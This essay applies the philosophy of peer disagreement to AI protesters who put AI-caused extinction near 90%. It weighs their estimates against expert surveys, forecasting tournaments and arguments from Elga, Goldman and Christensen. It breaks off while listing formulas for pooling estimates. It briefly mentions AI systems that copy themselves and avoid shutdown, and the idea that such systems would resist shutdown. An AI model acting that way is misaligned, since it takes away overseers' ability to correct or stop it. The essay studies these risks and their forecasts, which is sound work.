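# Peer disagreement and whether AI protesters may act on high extinction credences

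## What the protesters believe, what experts report and why the gap matters

Peer disagreement is a problem in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. It concerns how a person should treat her opinion once she learns that others who seem at least as well placed to judge disagree with her. Philosophers usually discuss it with small examples, such as two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. The movement against advanced artificial intelligence provides a much larger example. Since 2024 some of its members have blocked the entrances of AI companies and accepted arrest for it, and some of these people think AI will very probably kill everyone. Most AI researchers who answer surveys on this question put the probability far lower.

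Suppose a protester is 90% sure that AI will cause human extinction. She then reads that the median researcher in a large 2023 survey put the chance at about 5%, and that the median in the survey's newest round is 10%. How confident she should now be doesn't settle what she may do. She might lower her estimate to 30% and find that this is still ample reason to sit in front of a gate. Or she might have good grounds to stay at 90% but no right to act on it in ways that burden people who reasonably disagree.

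### Terms

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability from 0 to 1. The protester's credence in extinction is 0.9. Her extinction estimate is that credence plus any date and conditions she attaches to it. The expert median is the middle answer when one ranks the surveyed experts' extinction estimates.

An epistemic peer on a question is someone you should consider roughly as likely as you to judge it correctly, and an epistemic superior is someone you should consider more likely to do so. Someone can be your superior on one question but not another. For example, a machine-learning researcher may be a protester's superior on how neural networks learn, but no more likely than her to be right about what governments will do about them.

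Suppose the two friends with the bill have equally good records at mental arithmetic, and one calculates that each share is $43 while the other gets $45. Conciliationism is the view that learning that a peer disagrees should move your credence towards theirs. It is clearly appealing here because neither friend has any reason to assume that the other made the mistake. The steadfast view is that you may sometimes keep your credence despite the disagreement. Its defenders point out that if one friend did the sum properly, her working supports her answer as well as it did before the other spoke up.

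Deference goes further than conciliation. To defer is to replace one's own judgement with another person's because it is theirs, as most patients do when a radiologist reads their scan.

Civil disobedience is deliberate, non-violent lawbreaking meant to change a law, a policy or a practice. An unlawful sit-in at a company's gate is one example. The definition excludes a march with a permit, which is legal, and an assault on an employee, which is violent.

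### The protesters' estimates

Stop AI, a group committed to non-violence, announced a sit-in at the gate of OpenAI's San Francisco office for 21 October 2024. Its organisers expected to be arrested and planned to return after each release. They intended to plead necessity, a legal defence that excuses an offence committed to prevent a greater harm. The first trial of an AI protester followed, in San Francisco. In its press release, the group put the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that can do the work people do) would cause human extinction at more than 99%.

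One of the organisers then defended the number by arguing that failures in a self-maintaining population of machines would build up until the machines had made the environment lethal to people. The organiser claimed only that this would happen eventually, without giving a date, and assumed that AGI exists and persists.

The same organiser saw little value in asking people for their probabilities of doom and preferred to go through their arguments. He also disliked his own group's use of expert opinion. According to the press release, experts see a 14 to 30% chance of extinction. That range combined the mean from one survey with the median from another, which was smaller and had self-selected respondents. Some sympathetic readers objected to the 99% figure itself. One wanted Stop AI to drop it because natural allies in PauseAI, a movement campaigning to halt frontier AI development, would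 have to disown it.

Many protesters give no probability of extinction, or one much lower than 90%. They may also have other reasons to protest. Stop AI's organisers, for example, intended to testify in court about imminent harms as well as extinction. The protester at 90% represents the upper end of the movement, where the conflict with expert opinion is greatest.

The best-known argument for near-certain catastrophe comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if laboratories build superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. Yudkowsky refuses to soften this claim into a percentage, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Aaron Scher, also of MIRI, made a slightly milder claim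 in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), saying that if humanity builds superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than all humans, with current methods and understanding, "it would go catastrophically wrong". Both claims describe what would happen if superintelligence were built this way, without estimating how likely anyone is to build it.

### What experts report

The most cited expert figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research group AI Impacts. According to the group's *FAQ*, the survey has had four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues took part. The familiar "5%" comes from that round, which is no longer the most recent.

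Researchers answered the fourth round in December 2024, but its results appeared only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six venues, including the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. Another press report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, also gives a median of 10% and a mean of about 18%.

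| Round and question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023: human inability to control AI causes the same outcome, no date | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2023: AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2024: all three wordings together | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% |

The numbers in every row are for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a respondent's credence in extinction alone can only be equal or lower, and so can the median. People on both sides of the debate drop the second half of the phrase. Scher did so when he told TVW that the median researcher sees something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". He also added the condition that we keep building it, which is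 not in the question.

The wording of the questions also matters. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the event in the table's second question can't be more probable than the event in the first. Yet the median answer to the second question was twice as high. Different researchers answered the two questions, so perhaps no one was inconsistent, but a few words changed the median as much as it changed between the 2023 and 2024 rounds. A protester would be unwise to treat 5% or 10% as a measurement with a small error.

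The answers also don't cluster around the middle. Portfolio reports that in the fourth round 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of a December 2024 survey, evidently the same one, as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, which leaves an outsider with no consensus to trust. That describes the spread fairly, but the spread supports the protester less than it seems to, because researchers whose estimates differ by a factor of 25 can still nearly all disagree with her. About three quarters of these respondents put the risk below 25%.

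Two weaknesses of the sample could bias the figure in either direction. Nine in ten of the people invited did not answer, and the survey team thinks that staff at the frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it used to compile its list of invitees. The answers also predate everything AI systems have done since the end of 2024.

Researchers who speak publicly often give estimates above the survey median. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, sees a more than 10% chance of human extinction within the next decade, and that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, has given 10 to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. In interviews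 that SMARTmania summarises, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Palisade Research, the non-profit that recorded the interviews, concedes that its interviewees are not representative, because it found them through its own contacts and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

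Some academics give higher figures. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg gave 60 to 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and some thought nobody knows enough to estimate it. So the protester can find academics within ten points of her own figure, but she has to search for them, and the agreement of experts she chose for their answer is little evidence that she is right.

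### Conditional and unconditional estimates

Part of the distance between 90% and 10% comes from comparing different quantities. Yudkowsky, Soares and Scher make a claim about what happens if someone builds superintelligence with present methods, which is a conditional estimate. The AI Impacts respondents gave an unconditional one. They had to allow for the chance that nobody ever builds such a system, that governments prevent it, or that researchers find safer methods first. A standard rule of probability connects the two:

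P(extinction) = P(extinction if built) × P(built) + P(extinction if not built) × P(not built)

Suppose the protester's 90% is conditional on someone building superintelligence, and she thinks there is a 30% chance of that. If we ignore other routes to extinction, her unconditional estimate is 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%. This reduces the gap between her estimate and the expert median from 80 percentage points to 17.

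The conversion also works in reverse. An expert who reports a 10% chance of extinction and sees a 30% chance of superintelligence must think extinction is about 33% likely if superintelligence is built. The fair comparison is therefore between the protester's 90% and the expert's 33%, or between 27% and 10% once both include the chance that superintelligence is built. But experts can reach 10% in different ways. One who accepts the protester's 90% but sees only a one in nine chance that anyone builds superintelligence will also answer 10%. She agrees with the protester about the technology but disagrees about the future of the industry, and knowledge of machine learning is much less useful for settling that disagreement.

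The 30% figure is only an illustration, and anyone who expects fast progress will choose a higher one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI model will reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Such a model could still be far from superintelligent, so the forecast does not settle how likely anyone is to build superintelligence. But a protester who used 80% instead of 30% would arrive at 72%, and the conversion would close much less of the gap.

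An estimate of the risk of catastrophe can depend as much on how developers are assumed to behave as on whether they are assumed to succeed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models racing between developers. Its baseline is a 75% probability of catastrophe if development runs at full speed, a figure from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the same model, the probability falls to 5.8% under a common rule that coordinates the developers. Someone who believed the model and thought racing and coordination equally likely would report about 40% overall. She could quote 75% at a rally and 5.8% to an audience that assumes coordination, without changing her beliefs.

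It is harder to tell how much a stated condition changes people's answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard University. The question was adapted from the AI Impacts survey, with a parenthesis added to specify "unimpeded" AI development. The median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for the researchers surveyed in 2023. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, they chose from bands while the researchers wrote numbers, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference is due to the word "unimpeded".

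Some experts who would never join a blockade accept a conditional claim much like MIRI's. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if it builds it without more reliable ways of making such systems pursue the goals people intend. Axios reported this in the week he joined the board of OpenAI, the company whose gate Stop AI set out to block. He added that most people could then die, which is weaker than saying that everyone will. Experts may also give a low unconditional estimate because they expect somebody to step in. A reader of Hanania commented that some of the optimistic forecasts presumably allow for governments banning or curbing the technology, in which case they are poor evidence that nobody needs to curb it.

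Different time frames can also make estimates seem to conflict when they don't. Stop AI's figure of more than 99% has no deadline, while many forecasts stop at 2100. If AGI, once built, carried a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the total risk would be about 7% over 74 years and more than 99% over 5,000. One person could consistently hold both figures, but the 7% figure would justify far less alarm about this decade than blockade organisers usually express.

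Conditions and dates do not explain the whole gap. The clearest evidence comes from a conditional question that the Forecasting Research Institute put to its expert panel between May and June 2026. It asked how likely AI was, by 2100, to directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Experts answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI remains a capable assistant; in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability as 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. Extinction would nearly always count as such a catastrophe, so the same experts' extinction estimates should be lower still. The rapid scenario is also more favorable than MIRI's condition. It leaves room for better methods, and some forecasters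 expected early disasters to bring in protective rules before the death toll reached a tenth of humanity. Even so, the scenario assumes a large part of what the protester fears, and the median forecast was still only 10%.

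## Whether AI experts are the protester's equals, her betters or neither

So most experts give much lower figures than the protester, even under conditions that favour her. How much this should trouble her depends on how likely they are to be right compared with her.

### What makes someone a good judge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), how likely a person is to answer a question correctly depends mainly on her cognitive ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent on the question, attentiveness, distractions, biases and intellectual virtues. Two people can be peers without matching on every factor, since someone with less evidence may make up for it with more time or less bias.

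The table uses the most important factors to compare four kinds of people who might give an extinction estimate. The entries describe typical members of each group, and individuals vary a lot.

| | Ability | Evidence and background | Time on the question | Likely biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researcher | Strong technical reasoning, little practice at forecasting | Knows how current systems work, may not know the arguments about extinction | Often little | Career depends on the field's growth |
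| AI safety researcher | Similar training, more practice with arguments about risk | Knows the systems and the case for danger | Often years | Chose the field partly out of worry |
| Trained forecaster | Measured skill at giving probabilities | Knows how often past changes happened, learns about AI second-hand | Hours or weeks | Used to questions on which little changes |
| Well-read activist | Varies, and nobody has tested it | Knows the case for danger, often from a few writers | Often years | Has committed herself in public, at some cost |

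Attentiveness and distraction matter less here because nobody has to answer in a hurry, although a researcher filling in a survey may spend only a few minutes on the question.

It is hard to find anyone who is a better judge of extinction risk overall, partly because the question has several parts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists four questions on which worried and sceptical forecasters differ: when AI will far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for them, and how well society would respond. A machine-learning researcher is better placed to judge when AI will surpass people, and perhaps what goals it will develop. But an epidemiologist probably knows more than the researcher about how hard it is to kill everyone, and a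 political scientist knows more about how governments react to danger.

A lack of experts on extinction wouldn't by itself entitle a protester to ignore AI researchers' views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares being unsure who is better placed to judge a question to being unsure which of two people is heavier. They almost certainly don't weigh exactly the same, but if you can't tell who weighs more, you should decide as you would if their weights were equal. Likewise, a protester who can't tell whether she or a researcher is better placed to judge the risk should treat their disagreement much as she would treat one with a peer.

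The encyclopedia also distinguishes two kinds of peer. A likelihood peer, which is the sense of "peer" used so far, is someone you think is as likely as you to be right about a question. A conditional peer is someone you'd expect to be right as often as you when the two of you disagree. Suppose you are very confident that the climate is warming, and you think Taylor is as likely as you to get this right because she knows and respects the same expert consensus. You might still think that if she turned out to deny it, there would be a 95% chance that she was the one in error. She would then be your likelihood peer but not your conditional peer. Two students who have each been right in 40% of their past disagreements over homework, and both wrong in the other 20%, are peers in both senses.

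A protester can sincerely call researchers her equals and still plan to dismiss any who answer 1%. Whether she may do this depends on where her confidence comes from. In the climate example, the confidence comes from a consensus that Taylor also had reason to trust. The protester's confidence comes from her own assessment of the arguments about AI, which is what the researcher disputes.

### People who disagree about everything nearby

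In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) argues that a peer's opinion deserves the same weight as your own, but that people who disagree about politics or ethics seldom count each other as peers. On his view, once you learn of a disagreement, your probability that you are right should be the one you would have given before reasoning about the disputed claim, had you known the circumstances of the disagreement, such as whether the other person was tired.

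Elga's example is two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain dying infants and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these other questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong if they disagree about abortion, even setting aside her own reasoning about it. She therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer, and giving peers equal weight doesn't require her to move halfway toward Beth's view. Elga adds that if you think a friend has been wrong often enough on related issues, her disagreement should make you more confident in your own view.

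The protester and an optimistic researcher can look a lot like Ann and Beth. They may disagree about how soon very powerful systems will arrive, whether anyone knows how to align them (make them reliably pursue the goals people intend), and whether companies will accept lower profits for safety. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), suggests that such opinions tend to go together. He found two clusters of experts, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

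Field also found that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to share sub-goals such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. This could give the protester a reason to doubt them that doesn't depend on their conclusion, since we ordinarily judge people's reliability partly by whether they know the relevant arguments. But it's a modest reason, because people who are already worried have more cause to read about AI safety, so the worry may explain the familiarity. An expert can also have thought about whether a machine would resist shutdown without knowing the term "instrumental convergence". And 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so few of them were dismissing the subject.

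The AI dispute also differs from Ann and Beth's in a way that weakens the argument, because both sides will be able to check the answers to some related questions. The protester and the researcher can both see whether an AI system has reached a given ability by a given year, whereas no event will show Ann whether people have souls. They may also agree on more than they expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the sceptics gave a median chance of 90% that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%.

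The more basic objection appeals to independence, the requirement to judge a disputant's reliability without relying on the disputed reasoning. A protester who ranks a researcher below herself because the researcher thinks extinction unlikely assumes the point they disagree about. Hilary Kornblith makes the general point in *Belief in the Face of Controversy* that you can't insist other people's evidence or judgement is worse than yours just because they disagree with you.

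Elga accepts this, and gives a good argument for it. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and you start out thinking you are equally good at it. If you could assume a 70% chance of being right whenever you disagreed, then after many disagreements you would be almost certain that you were the better judge. It would be absurd to reach that conclusion without learning the result of a single race.

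He thinks Ann avoids this mistake because she discounts Beth for her views on other questions. But Ann and Beth disagree about those questions too. If Ann may use her contested view of souls to discount Beth on abortion, Beth may use hers to discount Ann, and each will grow more confident on learning that the other disagrees. The same could happen with the protester and the researcher. It seems safer for the protester to set aside all the related questions they dispute and judge the researcher's reliability by signs they could both accept. This may leave her with little evidence, like a novice who has to choose between experts without relying on her own opinion of the subject.

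### A novice's tests

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers five kinds of evidence such a novice might use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each side, other people's appraisals of the experts (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Activists usually prefer to discuss arguments, but Goldman notes that an expert's argument usually contains claims a novice cannot check. The novice may still notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves objections unanswered, and take this as a sign that the first has more expertise. But Goldman warns that a quick, smooth performance can come from debating skill or coaching. So a protester who watches many AI debates learns something about which experts know more, but perhaps less than she thinks.

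Counting heads is only useful if the heads are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios, which compare how probable some evidence is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Let H be the claim that AI will cause extinction, and suppose that experts X and Y both believe it. Then

P(both believe H | H) / P(both believe H | not H) = [P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H) / P(Y believes H | X does, not H)]

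Suppose X is three times as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. Learning that X believes H should then triple the novice's odds on H. If Y reached her view independently and is just as reliable, her agreement triples the odds again, to nine times their original value. But if Y would have agreed with X whether or not H was true, her agreement leaves the odds unchanged. Goldman gives the example of a guru with slavish followers, who are exactly as reliable as the guru but provide no further evidence.

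A thousand survey answers are much weaker evidence than a thousand separate investigations if most researchers picked up their view from colleagues. The same is true of fifty activists who were all persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Goldman adds that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. A worried minority could therefore be right to resist the majority, but it would need to show that it has those advantages.

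Credentials help identify experts on narrower questions. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because established experts certify people who have mastered the methods and facts those experts consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone understands how to train a neural network, but universities do not certify people in forecasting human extinction.

Goldman illustrates how interests can bias experts with a study of published research on new cancer drugs. In that research, 38% of studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The protester can reasonably suspect something similar in AI. A researcher whose salary and shares depend on a company's success has an interest in believing that its product will not kill everyone, and this can influence her even if she is honest. People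 who think the risk is very high may also refuse to work on advanced AI, which would lower the average estimate among those who remain. These effects can't explain every low estimate, since academics give them too, and some company employees give fairly high ones.

Many safety researchers were already worried about AI when they entered the field, before they had gained much of their expertise. Their high estimates of extinction risk are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the researchers had joined for other reasons and become alarmed as they learned more. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that the worried side also has more at stake personally, because if they're right they are among the most important people in history. He thought a superforecaster (a generalist forecaster with an unusually accurate record) has little to lose by raising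 her estimate from 0.1% to 2 or 3%. His point applies at least as strongly to a protester who has been arrested for acting on her estimate.

We don't know the size of any of these biases, so we can't assume they cancel out. But a protester who discounts industry researchers' views because of their interests also has to discount safety researchers' views and her own for the same reason.

### Eight weeks of argument

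If experts give low estimates because they haven't understood the case for danger, explaining it to them should raise their estimates. The institute's adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree, was a partial test of this, run in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the worried group had eleven domain experts. The institute recruited the worried group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common.

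Over eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, would be expected to change their estimates most. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
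| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% |

The forecasts are for an "existential catastrophe" due to AI by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines this to include extinction and any collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Even the small movement in the table owed little to the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

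According to the institute, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. But one reader pointed out that the sceptics' summary left out the first item on the worried group's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The groups seem to have differed more deeply in how they think about the future. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

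The groups also did not expect events to settle the matter soon. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could do things like copy themselves and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. Similar stalemates occur outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that no one's had, and 41% said that it was complicated.

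One could read the result as a defeat for the worried side. The reader who raised their personal stakes also argued that if a long argument fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records, it is probably too weak to overcome the usual failure rate of long arguments about the future. The protester can reply that those forecasters earned their records on questions with many precedents, and that a habit of expecting little change will fail exactly when something unprecedented happens.

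The worried group's figure is harder for her to answer. The institute had recruited these experts because they were worried, and after eight weeks their median was 20%. Even if all that risk comes from the powerful kind of AI that they thought 88% likely, their estimate conditional on such AI is only 0.20 / 0.88, or about 23%. That kind of AI may fall short of superintelligence, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, someone at 90% disagrees strongly with the experts on her own side as well as with the sceptics.

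### The forecasters' record on AI

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Today only an astronomer can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and check. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can recognise her expertise without sharing it.

The adversarial collaboration followed a larger forecasting tournament that the institute ran from June to October 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that neither group persuaded the other much in four months. The tournament also included short-term questions about AI, many of which now have answers.

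A follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The figures here come from secondary accounts. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that then occurred. Longterm Wiki, in a summary written by a language model, reports that they gave 2.3% to AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in 2025, and that domain experts were about 2.5 times as accurate on the benchmarks. That is a poor result for people known for their accuracy, but results on different AI benchmarks tend to rise together, so several misses may reflect one mistake about the general pace.

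Whether a forecaster's mistake about capabilities tells us anything about extinction depends on why their extinction estimate was low. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already gave a 90% chance to powerful AI by 2100. If they raised this to 100% and changed nothing else, their extinction estimate would rise from 0.12% to about 0.13%. They thought that even powerful AI would very probably not kill everyone this century, and a surprising result on a mathematics test doesn't refute that.

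But the sceptics also expected a slow transition. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, whereas the worried group's was 2045. They put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes over the next thousand years at 30%, mostly in later centuries. A sceptic who learns that AI is developing much faster than she thought should probably move some of that risk into this century. We can't say how much, because the bad outcomes included widespread misery and the loss of half the population as well as extinction. Her mistake also casts some doubt on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, on which the sceptics' low extinction estimates partly rest.

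None of this gives the protester a track record of her own. Karger and colleagues found that people who thought AI risk was very high made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the near future, and that they overestimated other people's forecasts. Their short-range forecasts therefore can't do much to support their long-range ones. A protester could build a track record by publishing dated predictions and counting her misses as carefully as her hits. The institute leaves open how much accuracy up to 2030 should raise confidence in a forecast for 2100.

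Suppose the protester trusts only the domain experts, who did better than the superforecasters on the benchmarks. Longterm Wiki gives the tournament's estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100 as 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for domain experts. The experts' estimate is about eight times the superforecasters', but still a thirtieth of hers.

The protester can reasonably deny that machine-learning researchers and superforecasters are her superiors on this question, because neither group has shown that it can forecast extinction. But she hasn't shown that she can either, so she has no independent reason to rank herself above them. For practical purposes, then, she has many peers, and many of them rely on some of the same sources. The worried experts have the best claim to be her superiors, since they usually know her arguments and have more technical training than she does.

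### Whether anyone's probability is good enough

So far we have assumed that some people's extinction estimates are better than others'. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that any are good enough to guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate a probability: counting how often something happened in similar cases, as an insurer does with car accidents; deriving it from a well-tested theory of how the event would come about; or relying on a forecaster's judgement. They argue that AI extinction has no suitable set of similar cases and no such theory, which leaves only judgement, and that nobody can check whether a forecaster's judgement is any good on events this rare.

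Estimates of very small probabilities are hard to check against outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.1% to each of 100 independent disasters, and none of them happens. Even if the true chance of each disaster had been 1%, the chance of seeing none would have been 0.99^100, or about 37%. So we could not reliably tell from even a hundred comparable cases whether her estimates were ten times too low, and for human extinction we have no comparable cases.

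This argument undercuts a protester's estimate of 90% as much as an expert's 1%. She has no set of similar cases to draw on either, her theory of how AI would kill everyone is not well tested, and nobody has measured her judgement on events of this kind. If she rejects the expert's 1% as a guess, she has to admit that her own figure is also a guess. Likewise, a company that calls her 90% unscientific has to admit the same of any low number it treats as reassurance.

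Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is about what governments should base policy on, but an individual who has to decide what to do may need an estimate, even a rough one. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends reporting two numbers instead of one. Belief is how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. If you know that one side of a die shows stars and two sides don't, but you can't see the other three, your belief that it will land on stars is 1/6 and the plausibility is 4/6. The gap between them reflects your ignorance.

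A protester who used this method might report a belief of 10% and a plausibility of 90%. She could no longer say that extinction is 90% likely, but she could still say that nobody has ruled out a very high risk and ask why companies should be free to take that risk.

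## How far conciliation would move a protester's estimate

A protester who puts the probability of extinction at 90% has many peers on the question, and most of them give much lower figures. A conciliationist would say that she should move her estimate towards theirs. How far depends on which of several formulas she uses to combine the estimates, and these can give very different results. For simplicity, suppose that she and the experts are estimating the same event under the same conditions.

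### Why a disagreement should move her at all

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, details the restaurant bill example to make the case for conciliation as clear as possible. You and four friends agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. You work out in your head that each share is $43, and one of your friends gets $45. The two of you have done this many times and usually agreed, and when you disagreed, each of you was right equally often. Neither of you is especially tired or has drunk more than the other, and neither feels more sure than usual. Christensen thinks you should now consider $43 and $45 about equally likely.

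Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, borrows a numerical example from the philosopher Carey to show why your confidence should fall when a peer disagrees. Two copy-editors count the mistakes in the same articles. They agree and are right 80% of the time, agree and are wrong 10% of the time, and disagree the other 10%, with each of them right in half of the disagreements. So before they compare results, each editor should be 85% confident in her count. If she then hears that her colleague got a different number, her confidence should drop to 50%, because she is right in only half of their disagreements. It should drop even if she has found no mistake in her work.

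Christensen argues that your own working is no reason to favour your answer, even if you can follow it and it looks right. Before either of you did the sum, you would have said that a disagreement could equally well be either person's fault. You already knew then that you would have convincing working, so having it now isn't new evidence. He compares the two diners to two watches of the same make, one showing 4:10 and the other 4:20, and says that wearing one of them is no reason to trust it more.

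Elga's equal weight view rests on the same idea, and a protester can apply it to herself. Before she had read anything about AI, she probably would not have expected to be the one who was right if her estimate and a typical researcher's ended up 85 percentage points apart.

### What independence rules out

Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, defends independence, the principle that one shouldn't use disputed reasoning to judge the people who dispute it. Without it, a non-expert could dismiss a roomful of experts by reasoning that a claim is true, the experts deny it, and so they must be wrong.

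You may still use facts about how you reasoned. If your friend says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, Christensen thinks you can keep your answer almost unchanged, because you have checked it against the total and have no reason to think your friend did the same. That kind of check goes wrong much less often than mental arithmetic. But being very confident isn't enough. Suppose a friend's entry in a million-ticket lottery is the sum of three long numbers on her ticket. You add them up, find that the sum doesn't match the winning number, and are almost certain she has lost. Then she adds them up and says she has won. You should become far less certain, because one of you has added wrongly and it could as easily be you.

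To dismiss the experts' 5% like the $450, a protester would have to show that she reached 90% by a kind of reasoning that seldom fails. A long argument about machines that nobody has built isn't that reliable.

She may have a better reason to discount some experts. Justin imagines two colleagues, Rory and Max, who know about the same amount of history. Max says that the Black Death never happened. If independence requires Rory to set aside everything she knows about the plague, she may have to start doubting that it happened, which seems absurd. Justin therefore reads the requirement more narrowly. Rory must set aside the common historical knowledge on which she and Max are peers, but she may count an article she recently read about the plague. Similarly, a protester may count the fact that she has studied research an expert hasn't read. This gives her no reason to discount the worried experts,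 who have usually read what she has. Justin also admits that it isn't always clear which evidence counts as common knowledge.

Another way to resist conciliation is to say that the evidence about AI allows both opinions, so each side may keep its own. Christensen answers with an example of two doctors who have studied the same patient. One gives theory A a 65% chance and the other gives it 35%, because they weigh simplicity and fit with the data differently. If theory A is true, the best treatment is excruciating. The doctor who favours it could hardly prescribe that treatment while admitting that her colleague's opposite opinion is just as well supported. In an interview with the website 3:16 AM, Christensen says he has since come to think that whether evidence allows only one fully rational response is largely separate from whether we should conciliate.

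### Combining two estimates

Pooling means combining several people's credences into one by a stated formula. As Weber notes, the standard interpretation of equal weight is that you should adopt the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average. Two other rules work with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the protester's credence is p and the expert's is q, the three rules are:

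Average: new probability = (p + q) / 2

Geometric mean of odds: new odds = √[p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q)]

Multiplication of odds: new odds = p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q)

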